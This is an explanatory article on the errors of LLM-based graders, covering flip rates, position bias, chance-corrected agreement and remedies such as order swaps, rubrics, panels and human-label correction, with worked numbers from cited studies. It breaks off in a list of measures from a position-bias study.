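# Refinements to LLM-based grading: order swaps, rotated prompts, tighter rubrics and multiple graders

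## What a model grader does and how its scores go wrong

A model grader is a language model used to assess the output of a language model, often a different one. The research literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) and calls the grader a "judge". Evaluators use graders for work that has no single right answer to match against, such as essays, medical advice or replies to dangerous requests, because having people read thousands of these is slow and expensive. Model grading is faster and cheaper, but some of the grades are wrong. To limit the effect of these errors, evaluators show the grader a pair of answers in both orders, reword the grading prompt, write stricter rubrics, add more graders, or adjust the final figure against a sample that people have labelled. Each of these refinements works on only some kinds of error.

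### Three ways to ask

Take the question "Why does bread rise?" and two answers to it. Answer A explains in one sentence that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. Answer B is three friendly paragraphs about baking that never mention gas.

In pairwise grading, the grader compares two answers, A and B. The prompt might be "Which answer explains better why bread rises? Reply A, B or tie", and the grader might reply "A". In pointwise grading, the grader sees one answer and gives it a score or a label. For example, it might reply "7" to the prompt "Rate this answer from 1 to 10". Rubric grading adds a written standard for the grader to apply, such as "Does the answer state that yeast gives off carbon dioxide? Reply yes or no". If only A states this, the grader should reply "yes" for A and "no" for B.

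A rubric can include criteria, descriptions of what each score level means, and a reference answer (a known correct or model answer). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by level of detail. With the least detailed, the grader gives one overall judgement. With more detailed ones, it scores each dimension separately, such as accuracy or clarity. The most detailed break the standard into minimal statements that the grader marks yes or no. Zhu (2026) used this last kind in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, where the grader gave a yes or no for each of ten checkable claims per science question. An evaluator can use the same rubric with either of the other two formats, comparisons and single scores.

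*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the formats pairwise comparison, single answer grading and reference-guided grading. It also noted the main trade-off. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing ten models takes 45 pairings per question, while single answer grading takes ten scores. But single answer scores can miss a small difference between two answers, and they are likely to move more when the evaluator changes the grader.

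MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions from that paper, did much to make model grading respectable. With ties excluded, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% to 82% of the time. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. They found model graders in under 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their grader against human judgments.

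### What goes into a score

A recorded score mixes the thing the evaluator wants to know with several things the evaluator does not. A simple way to write this is as a sum:

$$S = Q + L + O + W + F + C + \varepsilon$$

- $Q$ is the true quality of the reply, on whatever standard the evaluator has in mind.
- $L$ is the grader's leniency, a constant that a given grader adds to everything. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient stood 219 points apart, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human marks. (Correlation ignores constants, so it cannot pick this up.)
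- $O$ is the effect of order: what an answer gains or loses from its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues already saw verdicts flip with the order in 2023.
- $W$ is the effect of wording, meaning the difference between one phrasing of the instruction and another that asks for the same thing.
- $F$ is a reward for irrelevant features, such as length, headings or a cheerful tone. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) rests on this idea: human and model scores both reflect one underlying quality, and the model's scores also shift with measurable features of the text.
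- $C$ is shared error, a mistake that several graders make on the same reply. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trace it to hidden common causes such as overlapping training data or similar tastes in style.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise, whatever changes when the same grader receives the same prompt again.

The terms overlap a little. A preference for long answers belongs to $F$, but it is also shared error if every available grader has it. The terms' effects also depend on the grading format. In a pairwise comparison, the verdict depends on the difference between two scores from the same grader, so $L$ cancels out, while $O$ has its full effect because one answer has to come before the other.

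A plain sum is also a simplification, because the effects interact. The effect of a prompt's wording often depends on the grader. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) splits the variance of a large set of multilingual scores and attributes 8.7% of it to the choice of grader, 1.2% to the prompting strategy, and 5.6% to combinations of the two. One grader, Gemma 27B, gave much lower scores than the rest under the plainest prompt but similar scores under the others.

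### Why averaging removes only part of the error

Averaging several gradings of the same reply reduces error that varies from one grading to the next, but any error that repeats in every grading remains in the mean at full size.

Random error varies between repeated gradings of the same item, and averaging $n$ independent gradings reduces its variance to $1/n$ of what it was. Systematic error, or bias, shifts scores in the same direction each time, so repeating the grading with the same set-up does not remove it. Whether an error is systematic depends on the set-up. A grader's leniency is systematic when an evaluator uses only that grader, but leniency varies between graders, so it can partly cancel when the evaluator averages over five. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share.

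Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives the arithmetic for a score averaged over $n_w$ wordings, $n_g$ graders and $n_r$ repeated runs of each combination. Counting only the errors that change how replies rank against one another, the error variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma^2_g}{n_g}+\frac{\sigma^2_{wg}}{n_w n_g}+\frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_w n_g n_r}$$

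Here $\sigma^2_w$ and $\sigma^2_g$ measure how much the replies' relative scores shift when the wording or the grader changes, $\sigma^2_{wg}$ measures the additional shift from particular combinations of the two, and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ is the noise between runs. Only the last term is divided by the number of runs. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated scores, the four variances are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108, so a single grading has an error variance of 0.386. Running the same prompt five times on the same grader reduces that to 0.300, but no number of runs can reduce it below 0.278, the sum of the first three variances.

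The formula has no term for an error common to every wording and every grader. Kishore added such an error to the simulation by making all the simulated graders, but not the simulated humans, favor longer replies. The method counted the resulting variance as quality. *VoirDire* (2026) makes the general point that a panel's scores alone are not enough to tell whether the graders agree because a reply is good or because they all like polish. Separating the two requires outside evidence, such as human labels or pairs of replies that differ only in the suspect feature.

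Grading more replies doesn't correct a grader's leniency either. In the model set out in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), the noise from item to item shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the noise from the choice of grader depends only on the number of graders.

A grader can be repeatable and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated gradings. Yet one of the two answer slots won over 60% of the time. The test showed every pair in both orders, so each slot should have won 50% of the time.

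### Counting the errors

When the verdict is a label and not a number, an evaluator can simply count mistakes, provided someone has established the truth for the items in question. Take 1,000 replies from a chatbot, of which 200 are truly harmful. A grader labels each one, with these results:

| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 80 | 720 | 800 |
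| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the grader catches, here 180 of 200, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it clears, here 720 of 800, also 0.9. The two can differ widely. In Zhu's checklist study, the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the claims that an answer did not contain and rejected 0.1% of those that it did. Nearly all its errors were too generous, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

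Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. In the table that is 180 + 720 out of 1,000, or 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that cleared every item without reading it would match the true labels on 80%. Raw agreement also depends on which items are counted. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with human experts falls from 85% to 66% when ties and order-dependent verdicts are included.

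Kappa corrects for chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that two raters would reach by labelling at random, each at their own usual rates, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The grader flags 26% of replies and the true rate is 20%, so chance alone would produce agreement of $0.26 \times 0.20 + 0.74 \times 0.80 = 0.644$, and kappa is $(0.900 - 0.644)/(1 - 0.644) = 0.72$. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a real dataset with a similar gap between raw agreement (80%) and kappa (0.59).

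Kappa has its own weakness when one label is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the same grader would still have 90% raw agreement, but its kappa would fall to 0.24. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends measures based only on sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common the harmful class is.

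Most readers of an evaluation never see a table of counts, only the total. This grader flags 180 + 80 = 260 replies, so the evaluator reports that 26% of the chatbot's replies are harmful. The truth is 20%. The grader is equally good on both classes, but there are four times as many harmless replies to go wrong on, so the 80 false alarms swamp the 20 misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. For a true rate $\theta$,

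$$\text{expected reported rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the measured rate is too high if the true rate is below 50% and too low if it is above. A true rate of 2% is measured as 11.6%, almost six times as high. Comparisons between models are less distorted. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here, so a chatbot whose rate of harmful responses falls from 20% to 10% appears to go from 26% to 18%.

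Grading more replies makes a wrong estimate look more certain. If the grader flags 260 of 1,000 replies, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, which already excludes the true rate of 20%. With 100,000 replies, the estimate would still be 26%, but the margin would be under 0.3 points.

Repeating the grading might not help, and the counts alone can't show whether it would. Suppose the grader labels every reply three times and the majority label is kept. If each label independently has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the reported rate drops to about 21.7%. If the grader mislabels the same 100 replies every time, the majority vote flags the same 260 replies as before.

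### What each refinement assumes

Some of the refinements amount to very little extra machinery. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, implements the order swap as two calls with the answers reversed, keeping the verdict if both calls agree and recording a tie if they do not. Others need a panel of models or a budget for human labelling. Each one is a bet on where the error in $S$ comes from:

| Refinement | What the evaluator does | Error source it assumes |
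|---|---|---|
| Repeating the grading | Runs the same prompt several times and averages or takes the majority | Random noise |
| Changing the order | Swaps the answers, or reorders score options and criteria | An effect of order that reverses when the order does |
| Rotating the wording | Spreads gradings over several phrasings of one instruction | An effect of wording that differs between phrasings and roughly cancels across them |
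| Tightening the rubric | Spells out criteria and score levels, or adds a reference answer | Vagueness in the standard, which leaves room for leniency and irrelevant features |
| Controlling length and formatting | Equalises these features or adjusts for them statistically | A reward for irrelevant features that the evaluator can name and measure |
| Two graders voting | Combines the verdicts of two models | Errors that fall on different replies for each grader |
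| Larger panels | Combines many models, sometimes with weights | Errors that are mostly independent, or a shared part that the evaluator can estimate |
| Rotating graders | Divides the replies among graders in turn, and may keep models from grading their own family | Leniency that differs between graders but stays constant for each, and self-preference (a grader's tendency to favour its own family's outputs beyond their quality) |
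| Correcting with human labels | Measures the grader on a labelled sample and adjusts the total | Systematic error of any origin, at rates that hold outside the labelled sample too |

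## Finding out which errors a grader makes

An evaluator can find out which of these errors a grader makes before adopting any refinement. The five tests below start with the cheapest. Their order matters because some verdicts change even when the grader sees the same input again. The evaluator needs to know how often this happens before attributing a change to swapped answers or a different prompt.

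| Test | Error it isolates | What to try if the error is large |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the same items with nothing changed | Random noise | Repeat the grading and take the average or the majority |
| Reverse the order of the answers | Effect of order | Grade in both orders |
| Reword the prompt but keep its meaning | Effect of wording | Rotate several wordings, or tighten a vague rubric |
| Grade items with a known score | Leniency and rewards for irrelevant features | Tighten the rubric, or control for length and formatting |
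| Compare with a human-labelled sample | Whatever systematic error remains, including errors that graders share | Correct the total, or change the grader |

### Regrading unchanged items

The evaluator sends the same prompt to the same grader $N$ times and counts how often the verdict departs from that grader's most common one. For a pairwise grader that can answer A, B or tie, this flip rate is

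$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured flip rates for two OpenAI graders on 29 questions from ten categories, with 50 runs per pair of answers. The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rates varied widely by question, averaging 2.9% on 14 of them and 23.6% on the other 15. The pairs were hard to judge by design, since the graders scored the two sets of answers 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the flip rates mix noise with the effect of order. Measuring noise alone would require keeping the order fixed.

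Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, makes flips less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. At temperature zero the two flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four newer graders ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed, and found flip rates from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. Nearly all of those flips came from close calls. On items where its verdict changed at least once, it flipped in about 40% of runs. The flips mostly averaged out in the totals, and the models at the top of Gemini's ranking were the same in all ten runs.

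A high flip rate is a reason to repeat the grading when individual verdicts or narrow gaps matter. If the flip rate is near zero, repetition only adds cost. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict from 3 runs matched the majority from 50 runs 90% of the time, and 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. The unstable questions needed 15 runs to reach even 90%. These figures measure agreement with the grader's own 50-run verdict, which may be wrong.

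### Reversing the order

If a grader's verdict changes after a single order swap, the cause may be random variation between runs rather than the order. Suppose a grader comparing A and B in a fixed order picks A in 86% of runs and B in 14%. Two runs in that order will then disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. The evaluator should run each order several times and count only the disagreement between orders that exceeds the disagreement within each order.

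Grading each pair in both orders can also show whether a grader favours a particular answer or a particular position. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) sort pairs by whether the same answer wins twice, the same position wins twice, or the grader picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other. They tested 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist, so the right verdict was a tie. Two small graders picked a winner almost every time, but for different reasons. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same position won twice in 58 of the 60 pairs, an order problem that grading in both orders would expose. With Qwen2.5 14B, the same position won twice in 32 pairs and the same answer won twice in 27. Swapping the order doesn't catch those 27 errors, because the grader prefers the same text wherever it appears.

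Yagubyan's study lacks this separation. Answer A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A in every pair, and Yagubyan concedes that the grader's preference for answers from its own model family might explain part of the result.

### Rewording the prompt

The evaluator next writes a second instruction with the same meaning and compares the settled verdicts under the two. The meaning has to stay the same because, as Kishore notes, a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, and any change in the scores may be legitimate.

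Yagubyan compared two prompt wordings on ten questions, with 20 runs per prompt. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict changed on 2 of the 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. These results suggest that rewording may be a problem, but the sample is too small to show how often it changes verdicts. Even if the 20 comparisons were independent, 5 changes would be compatible with a true rate from 9% to 49%. Some of the five may also be noise, since 20 runs don't always settle a close call, and the added instructions changed more than the phrasing. Much larger rewording experiments now exist.

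For graders that give scores, item response theory makes this test more informative. The theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of the pupils from the properties of the exam questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat each answer as a pupil and each wording of the grading prompt as an exam question. The probability that wording $p$ gives answer $j$ a score of at least $k$ is

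$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the answer as the grader perceives it, and it is the same for every wording. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, so a stricter wording has higher thresholds. The slope $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the wording separates good answers from bad. Comparing average scores can't distinguish a wording that is merely stricter from one that separates answers less sharply.

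Choi and colleagues derive two figures from the fitted model. The first is how much the spread of $\theta$ among answers with the same score changes from one prompt wording to another. A relative change below 0.1 counts as stable. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in $\theta$ that is not estimation uncertainty, and they want at least 0.7. They tested seven graders with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in the prompt, and no grader passed on every criterion. Stability depended on both the grader and the criterion. For GPT-4o grading summaries, the first figure was 0.05 on relevance and 0.29 on coherence.

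When the first figure is bad and the second is fine, they recommend more detailed instructions. In a dialogue-grading task, these cut GPT-4o's figure for naturalness from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding a request for step-by-step reasoning cut it to 0.01. That request made GPT-4o-mini less stable on all five criteria, so it's worth rerunning the test after the fix.

The second figure is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues take a low value to mean that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the graded answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations of a related reliability coefficient, a grader with a fixed error rate scored anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied. Choi and colleagues' own results fit this objection. All seven graders scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on one yes-or-no criterion,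 whether a dialogue reply is understandable, which suggests that the problem is in the items or the scale rather than the models.

Another limitation is that the method estimates $\theta$ from the grader's own scores, so if the grader favors long answers under every wording, that bias looks like quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a related model with a term for each grader's severity, and fits it to 17 graders on 1,600 summaries that people had also rated. This separates leniency from quality, but a bias shared by all the graders would still look like quality.

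### Why a stable grader can still be wrong

A grader that passes all three tests gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict may still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how far consistency and correctness can diverge. Ding pooled 265,000 samples from 53 participants in a graduate course (the "runners"), each of whom drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The models were answering questions, not grading, so the evidence applies to graders only by analogy. The analogy seems fairly close for GPQA, because a model picks from a short list of options much as a grader picks from a short list of verdicts.

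On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 samples in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. For 28% of the questions, every runner who tried them got a confident wrong answer from GPT-4.1. (Ding notes that a few GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key, which would account for some of this.)

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data to find the source of the wrong agreement. On GPQA, 81% to 93% of it is what independent draws would produce if the model favoured one wrong answer to each question. Voting makes the resulting errors more common. If a grader choosing between two verdicts picks the right one 40% of the time on some item, a majority of three runs is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 51 runs about 7%.

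Agreement between different models has the same weakness. In a small follow-up, Ding found 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from each model's general habits.

Agreement between runs still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.59. It was most useful when it varied from question to question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 mini's runs agreed less often than GPT-4.1's, and their agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.35 against 0.20). The correlations were also higher on AIME, where there are far more possible answers. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples with no increase in error. An evaluator can reasonably use disagreement to pick items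 for a closer look, but shouldn't accept an item just because the runs agree.

### Grading items with a known score

The next test needs items whose correct score is not in doubt. An empty answer should get the lowest score and a reference answer the highest. If the grader gives the empty answer 3 out of 10, it is lenient at the bottom of the scale. If adding repeated sentences to an answer makes it beat the original, the grader is rewarding length. Exam markers calibrate in a similar way, using anchor sheets with agreed marks.

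In pairwise grading, the simplest such item is a pair of identical answers, which the grader should call a tie. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. They found that blank inputs need to be counted separately. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only inputs. Pooling the two sets gives a 67% failure rate, which would wrongly make the grader look unreliable on ordinary text.

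A grader that always answered "tie" would pass a test made up of identical pairs, so the evaluator also needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On 102 fresh items, Qwen2.5 32B never preferred either of two identical answers. When the answers differed, it picked the better one 82% of the time under a neutral instruction and 59% of the time under a strict one.

Known answers can also show which lines of a rubric are at fault, and rewriting a few lines is much less work than replacing the grader. In Zhu's checklist study, the grader made 85 errors across 130 checklist lines, and 25 of those errors were on five lines.

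### Comparing with human labels

Constructed items only catch the errors that someone thought to test for. The last test is therefore to have people label a sample of the real outputs, then count the grader's false alarms and misses. These counts are also the starting point for estimating error rates and correcting the total. Running a second grader on the same sample takes little extra work and shows whether the two graders make mistakes on the same items. If they do, a vote between them would achieve little.

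Raw agreement is a poor summary of this comparison when one label dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* gives an example, though it compares graders with one another and not with people. Six graders judged whether replies to requests such as credit assessments were safe. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each matched the other graders on about 85% of labels on average, but their average kappas were between 0.02 and 0.07, barely above chance. Most graders called nearly everything safe, so they would often agree by chance. Two graders that each label a random 92% of replies safe will agree on about 85% of them (0.92² + 0.08²).

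Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the other graders on only 45% of labels, because it called most of the replies unsafe on the principle that a model should not give such advice at all. A majority vote would hide this disagreement about the standard, but a clearer rubric could settle it.

Chance-corrected scores work poorly on rare labels, as the same study shows. Command-A's labels for whether a reply was a refusal matched across six languages 99.9% of the time, but the corrected score was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals. An evaluator in this position should add more examples of the rare class to the sample.

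How a grader disagrees with people matters as well as how much. When Choi and colleagues compared graders with human raters on the coherence of summaries, the quality the graders perceived rose steadily with the human score but on a different scale, which rescaling can partly correct. On the quality of edited images, the perceived quality levelled off or fell as the human score rose, so the graders seemed to be measuring something else, which rescaling would not fix.

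The labelled sample has to come from the task at hand. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 graders by kappa on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objective correctness.

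## Changing the order of answers, score options and criteria

Some graders change their verdicts more often when the answers swap places than when nothing changes. The usual remedy is to grade every pair in both orders and keep the verdict if the two calls agree. If they disagree, the evaluator can do one of four things:

- Call it a tie. Zheng and colleagues did this on MT-Bench and described it as the conservative choice.
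- Discard the pair.
- Average the two results. When the grader only names a winner, each answer gets half a point, which amounts to a tie. When it gives scores or probabilities, the average can still favour one answer.
- Ask again, in both orders, until one answer has more votes than the other.

The evaluator can also make just one call per pair and pick the order at random. This is cheaper and needs no rule for disagreements, and Zheng and colleagues expected it to work well on large sets.

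### How the rules compare

Suppose a grader picks the better of two answers 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the grader judges each pair once in each order and its errors are independent, it picks the better answer both times on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs and the worse one both times on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The two verdicts disagree on the other 44%, made up of 32% where the grader picks whichever answer comes first and 12% where it picks whichever comes second.

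Now let this grader compare two models. Model X gave the better answer to 60% of the questions and model Y to 40%, so X's true win rate is 60%. Counting a tie as half a win, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Pairs with a winner | Winner is correct | X's win rate | Calls per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, X always first | 100% | 72% | 64% | 1 |
| One call, X always second | 100% | 68% | 44% | 1 |
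| One call, random order | 100% | 70% | 54% | 1 |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 56% | 86% | 54% | 2 |
| Both orders, average of the two verdicts | 56% | 86% | 54% | 2 |
| Both orders, disagreement discarded | 56% | 86% | 57% | 2 |
| Both orders, ask again until one answer leads | 100% | 86% | 57% | 3.6 |

If the order is fixed, which model wins depends on which one the evaluator puts first. Every other rule puts X ahead, but none gives its true win rate of 60%. Swapping the order cancels the grader's position bias, but its other mistakes still pull the win rate towards 50%.

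Grading each pair in both orders and counting disagreements as ties gives the same expected win rate as grading each pair once in random order. The second call does identify doubtful pairs and make the win rate less noisy. With 500 questions, it cuts the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 1.7. Using the 500 extra calls on new questions instead would cut it to 1.6, so an evaluator who has plenty of questions and only wants the overall win rate may prefer a single call in random order.

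Discarding looks better than calling ties in this example only because every pair has a truly better answer. If X and Y do equally well on half the questions, most of the discarded pairs will probably come from that half, and the win rate will describe only the questions on which the models differ, which exaggerates the gap between them. Discarding can also leave very little data when disagreements are common.

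The 86% figure assumes that the two calls err independently. If their errors overlap as much as their accuracies of 80% and 60% allow, both calls are right on 60% of pairs and both are wrong on 20%. The calls then agree more often, on 80% of pairs, but the agreed winner is correct only 75% of the time. X's win rate, counting ties as half a win, stays at 54%. Usami and colleagues found such overlap in Qwen2.5 14B, which often preferred the same text in either position. On adversarial pairs, which are written to mislead a grader, swapping can lower agreement with the correct labels.

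### When asking again helps

Asking again helps only if the grader's verdict varies between identical calls. A grader at temperature zero that picks the first answer in both orders will probably do so in every later round, leaving the pair undecided.

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, found a pattern that lets the rule work with little compute at slightly higher temperatures. They ran three unnamed models at temperature 0.1 on five datasets, with 12 calls in each order. In every dataset, at least 93.7% of pairs got the same verdict on all 12 calls in at least one of the two orders. They attribute this to the model's own preference and its position bias pointing the same way in that order. In the opposite order the two conflict, so the verdict may vary.

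Suppose the grader always picks A when A comes first, but picks B, B and then A when B comes first. The two orders cancel out for two rounds. In the third, A takes a lead that it will almost certainly keep, so the evaluator can stop after six calls. Stopping at the first lead took between four and five calls per pair on average, 81% fewer than making all 24, with similar accuracy. But 24 calls is a very thorough baseline, and the method still takes more than twice as many calls as a plain swap.

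A grader can detect a real difference between two answers and still change its verdict when their order is swapped. In *Tampered ML* (2026), graders chose between an original piece of machine learning research and a version with a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in one order only. A separate grader, told what the flaw was, then checked the explanations behind those correct choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92.0% of its explanations and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. The correct verdict was therefore usually not a lucky guess, and recording a tie discards that information. A person who read both explanations might recover it, although in an ordinary evaluation they wouldn't know the flaw in advance.

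### Position bias and order sensitivity

Position bias is an average preference for whatever is in a given position. Order sensitivity is how often a verdict changes, in any direction, when the order changes. A study that measures only position bias can seem to contradict one that measures only order sensitivity.

Let $f$ be the share of pairs on which the first position wins in both orders, and $s$ the share on which the second position does. If the grader can't call ties, then

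$$\text{order sensitivity} = f + s, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{f - s}{2}$$

The position bias is the first position's share of all verdicts minus 50%. In the worked example, $f$ is 32% and $s$ is 12%, so the order sensitivity is 44% and the position bias is 10 percentage points. If $f$ and $s$ were both 22%, the order sensitivity would still be 44%, but the position bias would be zero.

A grader can have little position bias overall and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four graders compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, after forcing the summaries to similar lengths. When the summaries came before the article in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B chose the first summary in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second in both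 orders on 12.3%. Its position bias was only half a percentage point, but nearly a quarter of its verdicts flipped. Position bias can also differ when flip rates are similar. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5% in two political science replications, with a clear lean towards the second statement in one and almost no lean in the other. Noise accounts for few of these flips, since identical requests returned the same winner 98.6% of the time.

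In Norman and colleagues' audit, position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and over half of the 21 graders were at or below 0.05. A bias of 0.002 means that flips in the two directions nearly cancel, so a grader with a low figure may still flip often.

One reason the biases cancel out is that a single grader can favour earlier options on some items and later options on others. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés or colours favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. Vardasbi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias varied between items in the same dataset.

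The position a grader favours can also depend on the prompt's layout, so a bias measured with one template may not hold with another. In Zarei and colleagues' study, graders favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of grader and layout. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1.0%. With the article after them, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%.

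Other graders strongly favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted order-dependent verdicts on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one pair.

How the evaluator uses the verdicts determines which measure matters. Position bias distorts totals if one model's answers appear first more often, and balancing the order removes this distortion. Order sensitivity matters when individual verdicts have consequences, for instance when they become training data or decide which answer a user sees. Balancing the order doesn't make those verdicts more reliable unless the evaluator also acts on disagreements between orders.

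### How often verdicts flip

The early figures came from a hard test, because the answers in each pair were very similar. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write both answers to each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%, even though the prompt told them to avoid position bias. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its problem was the label "Assistant A" rather than the position.

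Consistency was much higher when the answers differed more in quality. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the closely matched Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the far weaker LLaMA-13B.

A larger study followed. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 15 graders on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and collected over 150,000 verdicts. They measured three things separately:

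- Repetition stability is 1 minus the flip rate on unchanged prompts. It was above 0.85 for nearly all the graders even at temperature 1, so noise alone doesn't explain the flips.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. On MT-Bench it ran from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- Preference fairness runs from −1, when the first position always wins, to 1, when the second always does. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on MT-Bench, which is nearly perfect, while failing to keep its verdict on a quarter of the pairs.

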